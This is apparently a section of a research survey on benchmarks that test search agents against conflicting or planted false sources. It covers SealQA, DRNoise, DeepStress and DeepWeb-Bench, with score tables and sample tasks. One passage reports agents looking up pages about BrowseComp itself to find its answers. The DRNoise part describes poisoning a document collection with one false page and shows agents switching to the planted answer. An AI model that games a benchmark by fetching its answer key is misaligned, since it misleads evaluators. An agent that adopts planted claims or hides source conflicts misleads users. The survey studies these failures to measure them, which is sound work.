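Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote the questions in *SEALQA* so that an ordinary web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Six researchers worked on them for eight months, and each question took more than an hour. Every question has a single answer that at least one web page supports. More than half involve telling apart similar people, things or events, and about a quarter have answers that typically change within a year.

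The benchmark has three parts:

- Seal-0 has 111 questions. The researchers tried each one on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, with and without web search. They kept only questions that every model failed in 10 to 15 attempts, and the "0" refers to that score.
- Seal-Hard has 254 questions. It includes all of Seal-0, plus difficult questions that did not meet the same strict standard.
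- LongSeal uses the 254 Seal-Hard questions but supplies the documents, so the model doesn't search. One page contains or implies the answer, among up to 50 that look relevant but don't help.

The question writers also recorded what a search was likely to return. The published percentages imply that searches for 144 of the 254 questions return a mixture of right and misleading answers, while searches for the other 110 return no right answer. SealQA therefore tests finding evidence almost as much as it tests handling conflicts.

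The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original study, with reasoning models at their high effort setting where they had one.

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| o3 | not tested | 14.4 | not tested | 32.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 60.2 |
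| GPT-5 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's score on Seal-Hard halved when the researchers put Google results in its prompt. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose slightly on those whose answers change quickly. The search results seem to have replaced correct answers that the model would have given from memory.

Conflicts account for only part of the difficulty. o3 correctly answered 34.7% of the questions with conflicting results, compared with 30.0% of those with unhelpful results. When GPT-4.1 received only the page with the answer, it still got 48.0% right. The questions are hard for people too. Five researchers who had not written the questions tried 50 from Seal-Hard, with Google and up to 15 minutes for each. They averaged 38.8% and the best scored 64%, while o3 scored 28%.

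When the right page came first, GPT-4.1 mini's score on LongSeal fell from 32.7% with 12 unhelpful documents to 29.5% with 30, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 24.0% to 3.9%. Moving the right page made no consistent difference, whereas HoH found order effects.

### More reasoning without a clear gain

Pham and colleagues also varied how much three OpenAI models reasoned before answering. The table gives the number of Seal-0 questions each model got right, calculated from the published percentages.

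| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2 of 111 | 3 of 111 | 2 of 111 |
| o4-mini | 7 of 111 | 6 of 111 | 5 of 111 |
| o3 | 13 of 111 | 19 of 111 | 16 of 111 |

They report a similar pattern for GPT-5 and suggest that longer reasoning can make a model more likely to be misled by its search results. The table shows that extra reasoning brought these models no reliable improvement, but it doesn't establish that reasoning longer misled them, because changes of one to six questions could easily be chance. Thinking longer about the same poor results can't supply a missing fact, so an agent might gain more from another search.

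### Seal-0 scores in 2026

The newest broad comparison is in *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, October 2026), which combines its own tests of some models with scores from earlier reports.

| Model | Seal-0 | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.3% | Pang and colleagues' test |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.5% | Earlier report |
| Glasseeker-9B | 50.0% | Pang and colleagues' test |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.5% | Pang and colleagues' test |
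| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 49.5% | Earlier report |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48.6% | Pang and colleagues' test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | Earlier report |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | Earlier report |

The best score has risen from GPT-5's 43.2% to 61.3%. Glasseeker-9B, the researchers' own model, has 9 billion parameters but scored about as well as much larger models, so training a model to search evidently helps a great deal. The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

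The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 47.7% in the table, but only 26.6% in *EvoSkill* (2026), which ran it in the coding tool Claude Code. Its score rose to 38.7% after the system practiced on about a tenth of the questions and wrote itself extra instructions. One instruction made the agent consider other meanings of the question's terms and check several sources before answering. The experiment didn't test that instruction alone, so its share of the gain is unknown. In *Seer* (November 2026), a model with 397 billion parameters went from 31.5% to 40.5% when a second system helped it choose each step.

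*Web$hell* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on Seal-Hard with four different sets of tools for reading the web. Changing the tools alone moved its score from 64.6% to as high as 72.0%.

Agents can also find a benchmark's answers online. Pang and colleagues checked five agents on BrowseComp, another set of hard search questions, and found that the agents tried to open pages about the benchmark itself in 2% to 11% of runs. Blocking those pages lowered one agent's accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%. SealQA's answers are also public. Pang's and Kim's teams both blocked known sources of those answers, but the original SealQA study did not block them for GPT-5.

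Changing facts make it even harder to compare results over time. Pham and colleagues promised to keep the answer key current, but an evaluator using an old copy would mark some up-to-date answers wrong.

### How selection lowers the first scores

GPT-4.1 scored zero on Seal-0 because the researchers had removed every question it could answer, so the score doesn't measure how well it handles conflicting sources. The published figures imply that, with search, it correctly answered about 36% of the 143 Seal-Hard questions outside Seal-0.

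Models that weren't used to select the questions can also start with low scores, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. An equally able model with different weaknesses would score above zero. Some of the early rise in Seal-0 scores may therefore come from models failing on different questions rather than failing less often.

Selection did find questions that are harder in general, though. GPT-5, which was not used to choose them, scored 43% on Seal-0 and about 80% on the rest of Seal-Hard. Some of that gap could come from faulty questions, since every model will fail a question with a wrong reference answer, but at least two reviewers and an expert checked each question, which should have caught most of these. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 39% failure rate on Seal-0 is still not an estimate of how often it would fail when an ordinary search returns conflicting pages.

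### One false document among true records

SealQA can't show how much of a failure comes from a particular misleading page, because the web changes and each agent finds different pages. *DRNOISE* (July 2026) isolates this effect with a benchmark of 100 tasks, which agents attempt twice using a closed collection of documents. The question and the true records stay the same, but the second time, the collection also contains one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer.

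One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer. The agent has to work it out:

1. A vendor directory shows that code V-73 belongs to Brindle Components and V-18 to Orison Fabrication.
2. Certification records show whose certificate was current on that date.
3. Shipping records give the planned and actual arrival of each delivery.
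4. Only Brindle Components meets both conditions.

A second set of records, including payments and gate logs, leads to the same answer. The added document is a short trade-magazine review that names Orison Fabrication. Unlike many false answers in RAMDocs, this one can always be refuted from the other documents.

The table gives average accuracy over three runs. The last column gives the share of tasks on which a model switched to the planted answer, counting only tasks it had solved without the false document.

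| Model | Without the false document | With it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

A single document lowered the accuracy of the four capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost only seven points, but it had solved few tasks to begin with. Accuracy also dropped in a different agent program, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

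### Why the agents accepted the false answer

The agents failed even though the true records were within reach. In all 100 of GPT-5.4's runs with the false document, its searches returned both that document and at least one true record. But it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and the share of runs in which it found a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. In two runs that the researchers examined closely, it gave the false answer even after finding records that refuted it.

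A simple model in the paper shows how a modest tendency to stop can cause a large loss. Suppose that refuting a false claim takes *m* steps, and that before each one, an agent that has seen the claim stops with probability *s* and accepts it. The chance that it gives the false answer is:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

With five steps and a 20% chance of stopping before each, the agent has a 67% chance of stopping early. Without the false document, the same agent could solve every task, because it would have no reason to stop early. The researchers did not measure *s* or *m*, so the formula illustrates the problem but doesn't explain the actual scores.

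They did test what would change GPT-5.4's behaviour. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on the 81 tasks it had solved in one run without the false document.

| Change | Correct, out of 100 | Planted answer, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 68 |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 56 |
| Warning to check summaries against records | 67 | 16 |
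| Warning, and a rule to cite at least two records | 64 | 17 |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 44 |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 67 |
| One set of records replaced by a report stating the true answer | 63 | 29 |

A general reminder helped only a little. The more specific instructions helped far more, but they described the trap by telling the agent that a summary might state an answer directly and that records should take priority. A developer could reasonably give that advice to an agent that works with company records, but it would be less useful where the summary is the corrected version and the records are out of date.

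The forum post is perhaps the most worrying case, because GPT-5.4 accepted its claim in more than half of the tasks it could otherwise solve, even though the claim was anonymous and hedged. GPT-5.4 was no more likely to accept the claim from an official audit than from a trade review, so it seems to have responded more to a direct answer than to a source's authority.

With all the relevant records in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. At least 59 of its 68 switches were therefore on tasks it could solve when the prompt contained both the records and the false document. Most of the failures seem to come from how the agent gathered evidence, although putting the records in the prompt also removed the need to manage a long search.

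The size of the drop doesn't show how often agents fail on the real web. Every task included a false document written to answer the question directly, which made it easy to find, while the truth was scattered across several records. The agents could also read only the excerpts their search tool returned, not whole documents. But the conditions are plausible, since a news summary often states plainly what a reader would otherwise have to work out from company filings.

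### Finding the answer and reporting the disagreement

Neither DRNoise nor SealQA measures whether an agent tells the user that its sources disagreed. DRNoise grades only the final answer, and SealQA accepts a correct answer that doesn't mention a conflict. An agent that correctly answers "Brindle Components" without mentioning the trade review would get full marks on DRNoise, but a user who later read the review wouldn't know whether the agent had considered it.

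In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) give agents some credit for declining to answer. They replaced the search engine with a program that writes one document per query, and set the shares of documents that looked trustworthy, were relevant and were accurate. Multiplying the three shares gives a reliability figure, ρ. A correct answer scores 1, a confident wrong answer scores 0, and declining to answer scores 1 − ρ. If all the documents look trustworthy and are relevant but half are false, declining scores 0.5. This separates an agent that admits it doesn't know from one that repeats a falsehood, but declining isn't the same as explaining that sources disagree. An agent can also score 1 by ignoring false documents and answering from memory, which happened with many of the easier questions.

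*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents report conflicts. It has 100 research tasks, each of which asks for a table of 64 answers, such as eight figures for each of eight Chinese carmakers. The answer key records whether the sources for each figure agree. When a question tests a conflict between sources, the agent must either give an answer within an accepted range or say that the sources disagree and cite a cause.

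One question is how much the carmaker XPeng's average selling price changed in a year. Two authoritative sources define the market segment differently, so the accepted answer is a fall of 3% to 8%. MiniMax M2.7 found both sources but gave only the higher figure, as an exact value, and scored zero. A model that gave the full range and explained its calculation could get full marks without telling the user why the answer was a range.

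| Benchmark | What earns full credit | Must the answer mention a conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| SealQA | The reference answer | No |
| DRNoise | The answer that the records support | No |
| DeepStress | The reference answer | No |
| DeepWeb-Bench, conflict questions | An answer that fits the accepted range, or a report of the conflict with a cited cause | Only if the answer is outside the range |

Two annotators classified 500 of the failed answers in DeepWeb-Bench. Silent choices between sources made up 18% of failures for the four best models and 14% for the other five. Failing to find a source was about as common, at 14% and 12%. These figures leave out silent choices that earned full marks, so the true rate could be higher.

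DeepWeb-Bench also publishes a "Calibration" score, which ranges from 16.4% for Kimi K2.6 to 34.2% for GPT-5.5. The score combines questions about conflicting sources with questions where the right response is that no reliable figure exists. In both of the tasks that Xie and colleagues describe in detail, the Calibration questions are about missing figures. The XPeng question belongs to a different category. A separate score for the conflict questions would be more informative.

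The grading is least certain for ranges, which the answer key often uses when sources conflict. GPT-5.5 graded all the answers, and its kappa with human graders was 0.82 on a sample of 200. Agreement was above 0.90 for exact figures and missing ones, so most of the disagreements were about ranges.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check full research reports for a fault they call contradiction neglect and sourcing bias, which covers both overlooking a contradiction and relying too heavily on one source. GPT-5 found this fault in 10 of 100 reports from a system that used GPT-5 and 23 of 100 from one that used Step-3.5-Flash. These rates are only a rough guide to how often a research agent fails to tell its user that sources disagree, because they combine two problems and the researchers did not count how many reports had conflicting sources.
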